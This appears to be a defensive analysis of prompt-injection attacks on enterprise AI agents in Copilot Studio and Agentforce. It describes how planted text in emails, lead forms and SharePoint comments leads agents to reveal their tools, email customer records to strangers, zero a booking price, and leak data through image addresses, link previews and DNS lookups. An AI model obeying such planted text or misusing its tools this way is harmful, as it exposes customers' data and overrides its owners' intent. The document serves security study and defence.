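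On the other side, F5's *Module 7*, a training text from a company that sells application security, compares a leaked system prompt to leaked source code. That comparison is less alarming than F5 intends, because much secure software has public source code, and a leak of private code does most harm when the code contains credentials or unfixed flaws. A more modest version of F5's argument is that disclosure makes an attacker's next step easier. OWASP concedes this, giving the example of a prompt that names the type of database behind a tool, which helps an attacker choose a suitable SQL injection. MITRE advises organisations to limit what they publish about the AI systems they use.

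OWASP and MITRE disagree less than they appear to, because OWASP is telling designers what to assume while MITRE is describing what attackers gain. A company can design its agent as if every attacker already knew the tool names and still prefer not to disclose them to outsiders.

Some configuration leaks are clearly breaches because they expose working credentials. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* notes that developers often store passwords and access keys in an agent's configuration files for convenience. A MITRE case study from January 2026 describes how the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly got into exposed control panels for ClawdBot, later renamed OpenClaw. He got the assistant's system prompt by asking for it, and found working keys and login tokens for other services, including Slack and Anthropic's models, in its configuration file. Anyone who has those keys can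 use them without going through the agent.

A name can also be confidential. If an outsider learns that an agent can search a file called "Redundancies, second round", the name alone reveals damaging information.

Zenity's two replies contained nothing of this kind. The replica logs in to Salesforce through a stored connection, and Zenity reports no leaked password or key. The replies named one spreadsheet and a few tools, which few owners would mind revealing. The more serious problem is that the replies reached the attacker. This shows that a stranger can write to the agent, change its task and choose who receives the result, so the agent may well send sensitive data in the same way. A security team that finds such a message in the agent's sent mail should treat it as a successful attack, even if the contents are harmless.

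### Whether an attacker could guess the names

If the names are predictable, an attacker might not need to ask for them. "Send-an-email-V2" looks like the connector's default label. Makers can rename tools, but busy people tend to keep the defaults. Descriptions can be just as standard, since Microsoft's older guide *Orchestrate copilot topics and actions with generative AI (preview)* says that the platform often fills them in for the maker. An attacker could build an agent with the same connectors and read the default labels there. Zenity has already published the name UniversalSearchTool, so finding that one takes even less effort.

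The attacker may not need exact names. The buyer who disputes her invoice never mentions Salesforce, yet her email leads to a Salesforce lookup. Microsoft's guidance on how agents choose tools is inconsistent. Some of it stresses a tool's name, while Microsoft's *Enhancing productivity with Generative AI* calls the description the most important factor. In either case, a plain request for customer records could lead the model to the same tool as a request that names it.

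Some companies also publish this information themselves. Zenity got a fair idea of the trigger, data and tools of McKinsey's agent from Microsoft's promotional video before sending any emails.

Names the maker chose are harder to guess. Few outsiders would guess "Customer Support Account Owners.csv", although they might describe its contents well enough for a search to find it. Custom tools are harder still, since they may have unusual names and require inputs in a particular format.

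Zenity's test can't show how much discovery helped, because the second-stage emails used the names found in the first stage, and Zenity reports no attempt without them. It would be easy to test this by having two groups attack the same agent, with only one group knowing the names, and comparing how many attempts each group needs. The difference may well be small for an agent built from standard connectors. After a wrong guess, the attacker only has to send another email, and the failed attempt leaves an entry in an activity log that perhaps nobody reads.

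## Using the agent's own tools for bulk data extraction

After the replica named its file and tools, Zenity asked it for the data it could get from them. The agent complied using only the access its maker had given it. It searched the attached file, called the connected tools, and emailed the results to an outside address.

### What counts as tool misuse

Tool misuse occurs when an agent uses a legitimate tool, with valid permission, for a purpose its owner did not intend. For example, the replica's owner wants it to email a representative about a disputed invoice, but it can use the same tool and login to email customer records to a stranger. In both cases Salesforce receives a valid request from an authorised account and has no basis for refusing it.

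In tool misuse, nobody's rights change and every program works as its developers wrote it. In privilege escalation, by contrast, the attacker gains rights that an account did not have before, for example by turning an ordinary user into an administrator. A software exploit takes advantage of an error in a program's code that a programmer can correct. Tool misuse can also happen without an attacker. Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* lists ambiguous instructions and flawed planning among the causes, alongside prompt injection.

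OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025) has separate entries for tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and unexpected code execution. It places prompt injection under "agent goal hijack". Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* explains that an injection is often the trigger for tool misuse.

The boundary with privilege escalation is less clear than the list suggests, because it depends on whose privileges one counts. The replica gained no privileges, but a stranger who could not open any Salesforce records ended up reading dozens of them. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) uses the term "implicit privilege escalation" for cases where an agent inherits excessive permissions, and Microsoft's Defender researchers use similar language about agents that run on their maker's login. Such language fairly describes what the stranger gained, but it is a poor guide for an investigator, who could search the logs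 for an account that acquired new rights and find nothing.

### What the replica sent out

Zenity's third email told the agent to send the contents of "Customer Support Account Owners.csv" in a message to an outside address. The whole file, about ten rows, arrived a few seconds later. Zenity says the same technique works on any knowledge source and can extract about 100 rows in a single iteration, which seems to mean one email and one reply.

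It describes no test on a larger file, which might behave differently. The agent's search can easily return all ten rows of a small file, but with 10,000 rows it would return a selection, and the attacker would have limited control over which rows were in it.

The fourth email contained instructions for using the agent's "Get-records" tool to fetch customer data from Salesforce, and specified where to send it. The reply contained complete customer records. Zenity put the number at "Dozens, as many as could fit into one email". Zenity calls this a zero-click attack, meaning one that needs no click or other mistake by the victim. The term is accurate because no employee took part in the run.

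### How many emails a whole database would take

Suppose a knowledge source holds 10,000 rows and each reply can fit 100. If every email returns 100 new rows, the attacker needs 100 emails. At one email a minute, that takes less than two hours.

Both assumptions favor the attacker. If only half of the emails work, the number needed doubles to 200. Repeated rows make a bigger difference. If each reply contained 100 rows picked at random from the file, the attacker's expected share of the file after *n* emails would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 63% after 100 emails, and reaching 99% takes about 460. A real search wouldn't pick rows at random, so this only roughly indicates how many more emails an attacker with poor control over the batches would need.

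For the CRM, "dozens" might mean 50 records per email. Researchers at Salesforce built two fictional companies for testing agents, with databases of 29,101 and 54,569 records. At that rate, extracting every record would take about 580 emails for the first company and 1,090 for the second.

Zenity showed one email's worth of records being extracted from a Salesforce sandbox, under the heading "Exfiltrating The Company's Entire CRM". A caption in the same post reads "Entire CRM records", which is accurate if it means that each record was complete. Zenity reports no second batch, so the claim about the whole database is an extrapolation. This is plausible because each new email starts a new run, and nothing in Zenity's account would have stopped the attacker from sending more. But it assumes that the attacker can get different records each time and that nobody reacts to several hundred messages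 going to the same unknown recipient.

Someone might well react to that many messages, but a single one is much harder to spot. Office 365 for IT Pros imagines an administrator searching the logs for the one entry that shows 500 customer records going to an address in Russia, and compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack. An attacker may not want the whole database. A competitor might value the fifty largest accounts more than the thousands of others combined, and fifty records might fit in one reply.

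### Two months to a fix

Zenity reported the vulnerability to Microsoft on February 21, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it 62 days later, on April 24. Zenity checked the fix the next day and found that its attack emails no longer worked. On April 28, Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical, listed its impact as information disclosure, and awarded an $8,000 bounty.

Microsoft did not explain what it had changed. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that tries to recognise injected instructions and stop them before they reach the agent. If so, the fix left the rest of the design alone. The replica could still fetch the same records under the same login and choose who received its emails. As is typical of tool misuse, the Salesforce connector had worked correctly, so it contained no faulty code for Microsoft to repair.

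Zenity argues that prompt injection is still possible in Copilot Studio because an attacker can reword a request to get past a classifier. That is likely, but Zenity's post includes no successful attack on the replica after April 24. A test that Tenable published in December 2025 is better evidence that agents on the platform could still be misused, although it involved a different kind of agent.

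### A travel agent that gave away a trip

Tenable, a security company, used Copilot Studio to build an agent that books holidays by chatting with customers, with no employee involved. Its tools for creating, retrieving and updating reservations were connected to a SharePoint file that Tenable had filled with invented names and card details. It also had a knowledge source with the prices of extras such as a spa day. According to SecurityBrief, Tenable instructed the agent to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking.

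Tenable began its test by asking the agent what tools it had, and the agent refused to answer. After Tenable reworded the request as a variant of a known prompt injection, the agent listed every action it could perform, with descriptions. Tenable then asked for reservations 23 to 25 and received the card details of all three customers. Finally, it got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

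The price change is tool misuse for the same reasons, although it is not data extraction. Tenable gave the agent its update tool so that customers could change details such as their dates or the number of guests, but the tool had permission to change every field of the reservation, including the price.

Tenable built both the agent and the attack, sells a product for securing AI systems, and doesn't say how many attempts failed. Three records are also a very small sample, and a careful company wouldn't keep card numbers in the same file as its bookings. More usefully, the test showed that the instruction to check identity did not protect the data. The agent did follow its instructions when Tenable bluntly asked about its tools, and refused to answer, so a developer who had tried only that question would have thought the agent was safe.

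### How a tool for one record returns many

Tenable had tried to prevent bulk extraction by choosing SharePoint's "get item" action over "get items", so that a customer could view only one reservation at a time. When the request named three reservations, the agent called the tool three times and put the results in one message.

The tool worked as designed, but its limit applied only to each call, not to the number of calls in a run. A person would eventually tire of repeating the calls, but the agent continues until it has what the request seems to require. Three reservation numbers lead to three calls, and thirty would lead to thirty unless the platform stopped the agent or the results no longer fit in the model's input.

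The tool also didn't check who was asking. It took a reservation number and returned the matching reservation, whoever it belonged to. SharePoint could not block requests for other customers' reservations, because they came from the agent's connection, which had permission to read the whole file. The only remaining safeguard was the instruction to verify identity, which the model had to enforce. Reservation numbers were sequential, so a customer with reservation 24 could easily guess that 23 and 25 existed.

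Other tools, such as the replica's "Get-records", are meant to return many records in one call. The agents in Salesforce's research can also write their own queries in SOQL, the company's query language, and one query can request every record that matches a condition. Replacing such a tool with one that fetches single records slows an attacker down, but Tenable's test shows that it does not stop extraction.

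Limits on individual tools can also fail when an agent combines those tools. OWASP gives the example of an agent that retrieves sensitive data through one tool and includes it in a response that the user can read, even though each step may be allowed on its own. Zenity's fourth email worked the same way. The replica was allowed to fetch records and to send email, and the harm came from doing one after the other at a stranger's request.

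### Permissions set the size of the loss

An attacker can extract only the data that the agent's tools can reach, no matter how many emails they send. For example, two copies of the replica could be identical except that one was built by a support clerk and runs on a login that can open 200 customer accounts, while the other was built by a sales manager and runs on a login that can open all 20,000. The same email would work on both, but the attacker could extract data from up to 100 times as many accounts through the manager's copy.

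In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at BeyondTrust, says that most organisations give their agents broader permissions than they realise. The access builds up through tools, knowledge sources and logins, so nobody grants it all at once. Connectors reach into mail, files, the staff directory, the CRM, IT support systems and source code repositories. When an agent runs on its maker's credentials, he argues, it can reach whatever the maker can, which is often far more than its users can reach themselves.

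An agent can use its maker's access only through its own tools and knowledge sources. If the sales manager can also read the finance department's mail, the replica still can't, because it has no tool for reading that mailbox. The data at risk is limited to what the maker's account can open and the agent's tools can fetch. With a broad connector, that is almost everything the maker can access. A tool that takes the record type as an input can fetch deals as easily as contacts, even if the maker only had contacts in mind, and an agent that can call other agents may be able to use their tools too.

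It is unclear how often agents run with their makers' credentials. Maxwell-Stewart says that Copilot Studio uses them by default. BeyondTrust's own post says that it "often" does, and Microsoft's Defender researchers say that it does so by default for certain tools. The researchers' version is probably the most accurate. They add that makers may choose this setting for convenience during testing, and that the agent then keeps the elevated permissions after publication.

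Administrators can prevent this with a control that blocks maker credentials. According to a Microsoft notice that itelio reposted, the control would become generally available on August 25, 2026, and would be off by default. The block also stops agents that run in the background, so companies with inbox agents have a strong reason to leave it off.

Maxwell-Stewart says the same gaps show up "almost everywhere", but he doesn't say how many deployments BeyondTrust has examined, and the company sells software for managing privileged access. The Defender researchers also report seeing such configurations repeatedly in real environments, again without giving a number. The evidence that permissions determine the possible loss is strong, because this follows from how the agents work. But the evidence about how much access a typical agent has consists mostly of the impressions of people who examine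 agents professionally.

### Whether models recognise confidential data

A model could refuse to send out data that its tools allow it to fetch. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) tested whether models do. They gave nine models access to tens of thousands of records from their two fictional companies and asked for information an outsider should not get: other customers' personal details and orders, internal performance figures, and company knowledge such as unpublished pricing strategies. The right response was to refuse, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had done so.

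The models almost never refused under the standard instructions, which did not tell them to protect confidential data. The highest refusal rate in single exchanges was 2.1%. The researchers then added an instruction to decline requests for sensitive information. The table shows results for five of the models in the fictional company that sells to other businesses.

| Model | Refusals, standard instructions | Refusals, confidentiality instruction | Tasks completed, standard instructions | Tasks completed, confidentiality instruction |
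|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

Huang and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between confidentiality and completing tasks. Their results support this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o mini improved the most in refusals and did no worse on ordinary tasks. Across all nine models, task completion fell by an average of less than one percentage point in single exchanges and about 2.5 points in longer conversations, where the instruction was also less effective for most models.

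The near-zero figures measure how often the judge saw a refusal or some other sign that the agent recognised the request as confidential, not how often the agents disclosed the data. An agent that searched for a customer's phone number, failed to find it and said so would have counted as unaware, and these agents failed at many tasks. All nine models are also several generations old.

Newer models do better, though not well enough to rely on. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested 19 current models in October 2026 on 41 tasks in simulated copies of Salesforce, Zendesk, Slack and other business systems. No person reviewed the agents' actions beforehand. A gateway blocked and recorded each attempted change, so a confidential figure in a draft reply to a customer counted as a disclosure even though the reply was never sent.

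In 249 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer (about 11%), the agent sent sensitive data to the wrong audience. Eighteen of the 19 models did so at least once. The 11% understates how often models fail when they have the opportunity, because many of the tasks didn't require keeping anything secret. In one that did, a customer asked about the health of its account, and the answer was stored next to a confidential score of how likely the customer was to leave. Twelve models told the customer the score in at least one of three runs, and seven of them did so in all three.

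The models differed widely. In a group of 12 tasks with confidential fields or misleading documents, Claude Opus 5.5 committed at least one violation in 3 of 36 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33. But Astra committed no violations on tickets containing patient data, perhaps because a patient's date of birth is more obviously private than a number in a sales database. If so, CRM agents may be more prone to violations. The instructions for most of the tasks did not specify who may receive which data, so Sadon and colleagues were largely measuring the models' own judgment.

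Explicit instructions can improve that judgment considerably. *Trilemma* (2026) tested, among other things, whether seven open-weight models would reveal a colleague's private preference about working with someone called Bob. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of agents revealed it, compared with 29% under a moderate instruction and 1% under a strong one. Under the strong instruction, however, the agents deceived others more often and still disclosed a different kind of personal information. They also tended to check messages only for explicit names before posting, and overlooked what a reader could work out from the rest of the sentence.

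A maker should therefore write the instruction, but shouldn't rely on it as heavily as Tenable's agent did. The agents in *Trilemma* were under pressure to finish a task, whereas an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works. Models may be more likely to refuse bulk requests, since a demand for a hundred customers' records looks more suspicious than a question about one score. Tenable's agent gave no sign of this when it went from one reservation to three, but an honest customer with a large family might also ask for three.

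## How extracted data leaves the organisation

When an agent fetches fifty customer records at a stranger's request, the records enter the model's input, which is still on a platform the company trusts with them. The harm to customers begins when the records reach the stranger. The exfiltration channel is the route the records take out of the organisation. In Zenity's test of the replica, it was an ordinary email.

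An attacker who wants to steal data needs a channel to send it out of the organisation. Other misuse may not need one, as when Tenable got its travel agent to change a trip's price to $0. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, calls preventing exfiltration the biggest continuing challenge in the design of agentic systems. A company could let a model read hostile text and confidential records in the same run without losing data if every outbound channel were closed, but the difficulty is knowing how many channels there are.

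### Channels that appear in the agent's configuration

An email tool is the most obvious channel and can carry more data than most. The replica's tool accepted any recipient, and a single message carried dozens of complete Salesforce records.

A maker might restrict the agent to replying only to the person who wrote in. That would help when an attacker has hidden an instruction in a shared document, because the reply would go to the innocent person who asked about the document, but it wouldn't help when the attacker writes to the agent directly. Office 365 for IT Pros describes the leak from the replica as an emailed response to the attacker, and an agent that handles customer requests often has to be able to reply to customers.

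In a public chat, the agent's reply can itself carry data out of the organisation. Tenable's travel agent revealed three customers' card details in the chat to the person who asked for them, without needing an email tool. Closing that channel would stop the agent from replying at all, so protection has to come from limiting what the agent can fetch.

### Channels that need no tool

An agent can also leak data just by writing an answer, if the program that displays the answer contacts an outside server while doing so.

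The oldest method uses images. Many chat windows display images, which the model adds to its answer by writing their web addresses. To display an image, the reader's browser requests it from the server at that address, and the request includes most of the address itself. If an injected instruction gets the model to put a customer's name into an address on the attacker's server, the browser sends the attacker the name as soon as the answer appears. According to Zenity, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on a Bing agent on June 18, 2023. Two years later, the research group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but someone normally has to click it.

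Some chat programs, such as Slack and Discord, make that click unnecessary because they fetch posted links to show a title and a preview picture. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, explains that a chatbot with access to private data could post a link containing some of that data, and fetching the preview alone would send it to the linked site. He credits the idea to Rehberger, who also pointed out that a program posting to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages. A developer who knows about the problem can easily do this, but a maker who picks a ready-made Slack connector from a list may never see the setting.

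The least visible channel is a lookup in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates server names into numeric addresses. A program has to look up a server's name before contacting it, and the query can reach a DNS server run by the domain's owner. If an attacker owns the domain and the name contains a piece of customer data, the attacker can read that data in the query log, even if the program never loads a page or picture.

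A maker can find the email tool in the agent's list of tools, but the list doesn't show whether a chat window loads images or Slack previews links, because those are features of the programs that display the agent's answers. Someone who removes the email tool to contain an agent may therefore wrongly believe that it can no longer send anything out.

These channels differ greatly in how much data they can carry. A full domain name has at most 253 characters, so one lookup might hold a few company names and deal sizes, while one email can hold dozens of records. But even a small amount of data can do a lot of damage if it gives access to more. Willison's May 2026 post describes Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents send email to the user's own inbox without approval. These emails stayed inside the company, but they could contain external images, which loaded when the user opened the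 message. OneDrive can create download links that work without a login, so an attacker who received one such link through an image request could fetch the whole file.

### Three ways out of Agentforce

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets its customers put a form on their websites for potential buyers, known as leads. Each submission becomes a record in the CRM, where an employee or an agent will eventually read it. Within a year, three security companies planted instructions through this feature and got customer data out of Agentforce, each by a different route.

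Noma Security demonstrated the first of these attacks, which it named ForcedLeak, against Salesforce's Agentforce. It put instructions for the AI agent in the description field of a sales enquiry form. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), the field accepts up to 42,000 characters, which is far more than an enquiry requires. When an employee later asked the agent a routine question about the lead, the agent followed the instructions, collected data from the CRM and wrote it into the address of an image. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that the demonstration collected email addresses.

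Salesforce's list of domains that its pages could contact should have stopped the image from loading. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5. Noma explained on Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, that an expired domain keeps its trusted status even when an attacker controls it.

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce took the domain back and, on September 8, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce's output. Noma published its findings on September 25. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), up from an initial 9.1.

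The second measure applied to more than the one lapsed domain. PromptArmor explains that when the Salesforce web app displays an agent's answer, it removes every address that isn't on the trusted list, which stops an attacker's image from loading. The measure didn't cover emails that the agent sends with its own tool, because they don't pass through the web app's display.

Capsule Security used that route in PipeLeak, which it published on April 15, 2026. The instructions again came through a public lead form that required no login. When an employee asked the agent to look at the lead, the agent fetched CRM data and emailed it to an outside address. *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), an article from VentureBeat, reports that the employee saw no sign that data had left the company. Capsule also found no cap on the volume of data the agent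 could send. "We did not get to any limitation", its chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat.

Paz added that the agent would continue until it had leaked the whole CRM. The test as VentureBeat reports it doesn't support a claim that strong, since the article gives no number of records and no size for the test database. Capsule also had a reason to make the finding sound dramatic, because it came out of stealth the same day with $7 million of funding and a product that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Still, if one run can send batch after batch, the attacker no longer needs the hundreds of separate emails it would have taken to empty a CRM through Zenity's replica.

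Accounts of Salesforce's response conflict. On the day of publication, VentureBeat, relying on Capsule, wrote that Salesforce had closed the route through web addresses but not the one through email, and had issued no public advisory. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) says that both companies had patched their flaws. The accounts may differ because Salesforce acted or commented later. Claw Times relays a statement from Salesforce that it had remedied the scenario and that agents now ask for confirmation by default before they send email. Neither Security Boulevard nor Claw Times reports that anyone outside Salesforce has tested the fix.

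Zenity found the third route. In its SalesBleed attack, an agent read a lead record with planted instructions, queried the CRM for company names and deal sizes, and leaked them through DNS lookups. The list of trusted addresses, which should have prevented this, failed because a filter can only remove addresses it recognises, and Zenity found a gap in how Salesforce's filter recognised them. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity told Salesforce in June, Salesforce fixed the gap on August 18, and Zenity published on September 24.

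Zenity asked only for company names and deal sizes, but it says the instructions could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical sales deployment includes accounts and contacts. This is plausible because the channel doesn't depend on the kind of data, although a large theft would take many lookups.

As far as the published accounts show, Salesforce responded to ForcedLeak and SalesBleed by closing the channel through which data could leave, and did not stop the agent from obeying text in a lead record. That choice is defensible because nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, whereas ordinary software can reliably remove an address it recognises. ForcedLeak came from a neglected list and SalesBleed from a bug in a filter, and a company can fix both completely.

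PipeLeak is more troubling because the email tool worked as its developers intended. It was also the simplest of the three attacks, since the attacker didn't have to buy a domain on the trusted list or get past a filter. The later attacks were therefore not simply more sophisticated responses to better defences. If agents could already send email in September 2025, as seems likely, listing every way data could leave Agentforce would have identified Capsule's route seven months earlier.

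According to Paz, an attacker can exploit any agent that can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources and can send messages outside the company. Zenity gives a similar list after SalesBleed, but replaces external communication with the display of links, images or other rich content to users. Zenity thereby leaves out email, the only channel Capsule used, but warns makers who would not think of a chat window as a way to communicate with outsiders.

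### ShareLeak and the January patch

Capsule found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio and named it ShareLeak. A stranger typed instructions into the comment field of a public SharePoint form. Copilot Studio added the comment to the agent's own instructions without checking it, and the agent gave both the same authority. The agent looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it through Outlook to an address Capsule had chosen.

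Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the email containing the data was still sent. Data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving a company, did not catch it because the email went through an Outlook action that counted as authorised.

Reports disagree about whether this happened before or after Microsoft fixed the flaw. The body of VentureBeat's article places the leak during Capsule's testing and doesn't support the claim that data kept leaking after the fix. The article's headline suggests that it did, because it mentions the patch and then says data was exfiltrated "anyway", a word that in the body refers to the safety system's warning. Claw Times goes further than the headline, with a section called "The Patch That Didn’t Hold".

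Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it eleven days later, and the patch followed on January 15, 2026. The data almost certainly left before the patch, because VentureBeat mentions no later test and advises companies to look for signs of theft between November 24 and January 15, which would be odd advice if the patch had failed. Capsule's demonstration does not show whether a reworded attack would succeed today.

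The period VentureBeat recommends checking may be too short, because an attacker could have found the flaw before Capsule did. A careful company would check from the day its agent went live.

There is no good evidence that anyone exploited the Copilot Studio and Agentforce flaws in practice. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes them as exploited, but an AI system generated the entry's summary, and VentureBeat's article describes only Capsule's own tests.

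Microsoft listed ShareLeak in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software flaws, as CVE-2026-21520. Capsule called that "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. A CVE number lets a security team track a flaw alongside its other work, and PipeLeak had none when Capsule published it. But administrators would have learned little from ShareLeak's entry. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record, dates from January 22, almost three months before Capsule explained the attack. It says only that an attacker without a login could view sensitive information over a network, and doesn't mention forms, email or prompt injection. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) repeats the same description.

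Microsoft scored ShareLeak at 7.5, well below ForcedLeak's 9.4, but the gap is a poor measure of how much data each flaw could expose. ShareLeak's score combines 3.9 points for ease of attack, the maximum in that version of the scoring system, with 3.6 for impact. The impact points reflect a severe loss of confidentiality. They are no higher because Microsoft judged that the attacker could not alter data or disrupt the service, and that the damage stayed within a single system's authority.

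### What "zero-click" covers

Security companies call several of these attacks zero-click. The term is accurate in that no victim makes a mistake, but some of the attacks still involve a person doing something.

| Case | What the attacker does | What an employee does |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity's replica | Sends an email | Nothing |
| ShareLeak | Fills in a SharePoint form | Nothing, if the form triggers the agent |
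| ForcedLeak | Fills in a lead form | Asks the agent a routine question about the lead |
| PipeLeak | Fills in a lead form | Asks the agent to review the lead |
| SalesBleed | Fills in a lead form | Uses the agent for ordinary work on the record |

Poireault lists an agent that shows links or images in a user interface as one element of the SalesBleed attack, which implies that an employee was using the agent. He also writes that the attack worked "without any interaction from the victim", which is true if interaction means responding to something the attacker sent.

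The CVSS scoring system has changed to reflect this difference. Version 3.1, which Microsoft used for ShareLeak, records only whether anyone other than the attacker has to take part. Version 4.0, from 2023, distinguishes between active participation, such as deliberately clicking the attacker's link, and passive participation, in which the victim does something normal and has no reason to suspect an attack. An employee who asks Agentforce about a new lead is clearly participating passively.

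Attacks on assistants also vary in how much the user has to do. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), published in mid-June, described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed one click on a link. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and scored it at only 6.5, partly because of that click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on December 3, described three attacks that needed only a hostile email and an employee's normal request to Copilot. Microsoft had patched all three between September 17 and November 15, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

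Training employees to be careful helps against attacks that need a click, but it does almost nothing against an attack that begins with a routine question about new leads, because the company bought the agent to answer such questions. Training is therefore as little help in the Agentforce cases as in the inbox case.

Lead forms give the attacker much less control over timing than email does. Zenity could receive a reply within seconds and use it in a later email; the third of its four emails used a file name from the reply to the first. An attacker who plants instructions in a lead form has to wait for someone in sales to ask the agent about that lead. If the first attempt fails, the attacker has to submit another form and wait again. Learning the agent's tools by trial and error could therefore take weeks instead of a few messages, and each odd-looking lead gives an employee another chance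 to notice the attack. These delays help the organisation less against an attack like PipeLeak, where a single successful run with no volume cap may be all the attacker needs.

How much data the attacker gets can also depend on which employee uses the agent. An Agentforce agent for employees works with the permissions of the person using it, so the same planted lead might expose a few accounts when a trainee asks about it and a whole region's accounts when the sales director does. The attacker can't choose which employee asks. An inbox agent in Copilot Studio always runs on its maker's credentials, so an attacker who has found out what the agent can reach will have the same access with the next email.

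## What counts as human approval

After Capsule reported PipeLeak, Salesforce recommended putting a human in the loop, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*. "Human in the loop" could describe an employee chatting with the agent, an administrator who reads the logs once a week, or a manager who approves each email before it is sent, but only the manager can stop a particular email.

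Human approval is a step at which an authorised person must accept a specific action before it takes effect. A step counts as approval only if it meets four conditions:

1. It concerns a specific action, such as one email with a particular recipient and particular contents.
2. The person sees that action before it takes effect.
3. The person has the authority to decide on it.
4. The person can refuse, and the action then doesn't happen.

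*Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) describes three teams that say their agents require human approval. The first team's system shows an approval card in Microsoft Teams, but no process waits for the answer. The second team's system has a yes-or-no field that the calling program fills in itself. The third team's system stops the run before the tool call and resumes it only after an identified person has made a decision. Bertram accepts only the third as an approval gate because it is the only one that actually stops the run.

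The platform has to enforce the pause for approval, because an instruction to the model can't. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* includes a sample agent whose instructions end by telling it never to modify anything without the user's approval. That agent can't modify anything, since it can only look up incidents and search the web. But if someone copied the instruction into an agent with an update tool, the agent would still have no enforced approval step.

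### Presence, permission, monitoring and review

The employee in the PipeLeak demonstration was present while the agent worked, but this didn't protect the company because she didn't know about the email and so couldn't refuse it.

Permission determines what an agent can reach, and someone usually grants it once, during set-up. Microsoft distinguishes it from approval in its documentation for an agent that manages systems on Azure, its cloud platform. The approval setting determines whether the agent asks before acting, permissions determine whether it can reach the resource, and the agent needs both to act. The replica's maker gave the agent permission for every later lookup by storing a Salesforce login in it, but did not approve any of those lookups and would surely have refused some.

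Monitoring can raise an alarm without stopping anything. ServiceNow has a "kill switch" that monitors for runaway agents, but by default it only issues a warning when it detects a breach. Under the default settings, a breach requires 25 suspicious records in one observation window, and a record counts as suspicious after five "fires", presumably five runs of an agent. An attack that needs only one successful email would fall far below these thresholds.

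Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works for actions that someone can undo. The Azure agent has an autonomous mode in which, according to Microsoft, it acts immediately and reports what it did. If Tenable's travel agent sets the price of a trip to $0, an employee who reads such a report can restore the price before the customer travels. But if an agent sends customer records to a stranger, nobody can get them back.

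Copilot Studio also offers an approval step without a human. Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* describes a language model that compares a request with the company's rules and returns "Approved" or "Rejected", with its reasons. The model may catch many bad requests, but an attacker could have written some of the text it reads, so it may be vulnerable to the same prompt injection as the agent it checks. Microsoft's *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)*, a training exercise, combines an AI policy check with human approval so that managers see only claims that require their judgement. The claims that managers don't see have no human approval, even if the policy check is accurate.

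### The attacker who confirms his own request

AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends asking an application's users to confirm an action as a safeguard against prompt injection. This makes sense when the malicious text is in data the agent retrieved, because an innocent user may notice that the agent is about to do something they didn't request.

In a public chat, the user may have written the attack. If Tenable's AI travel agent had asked "Change the price to $0?", Tenable's tester would have said yes. The request would have been specific, and the tester could have refused it before the price changed, but the tester had no authority over the price.

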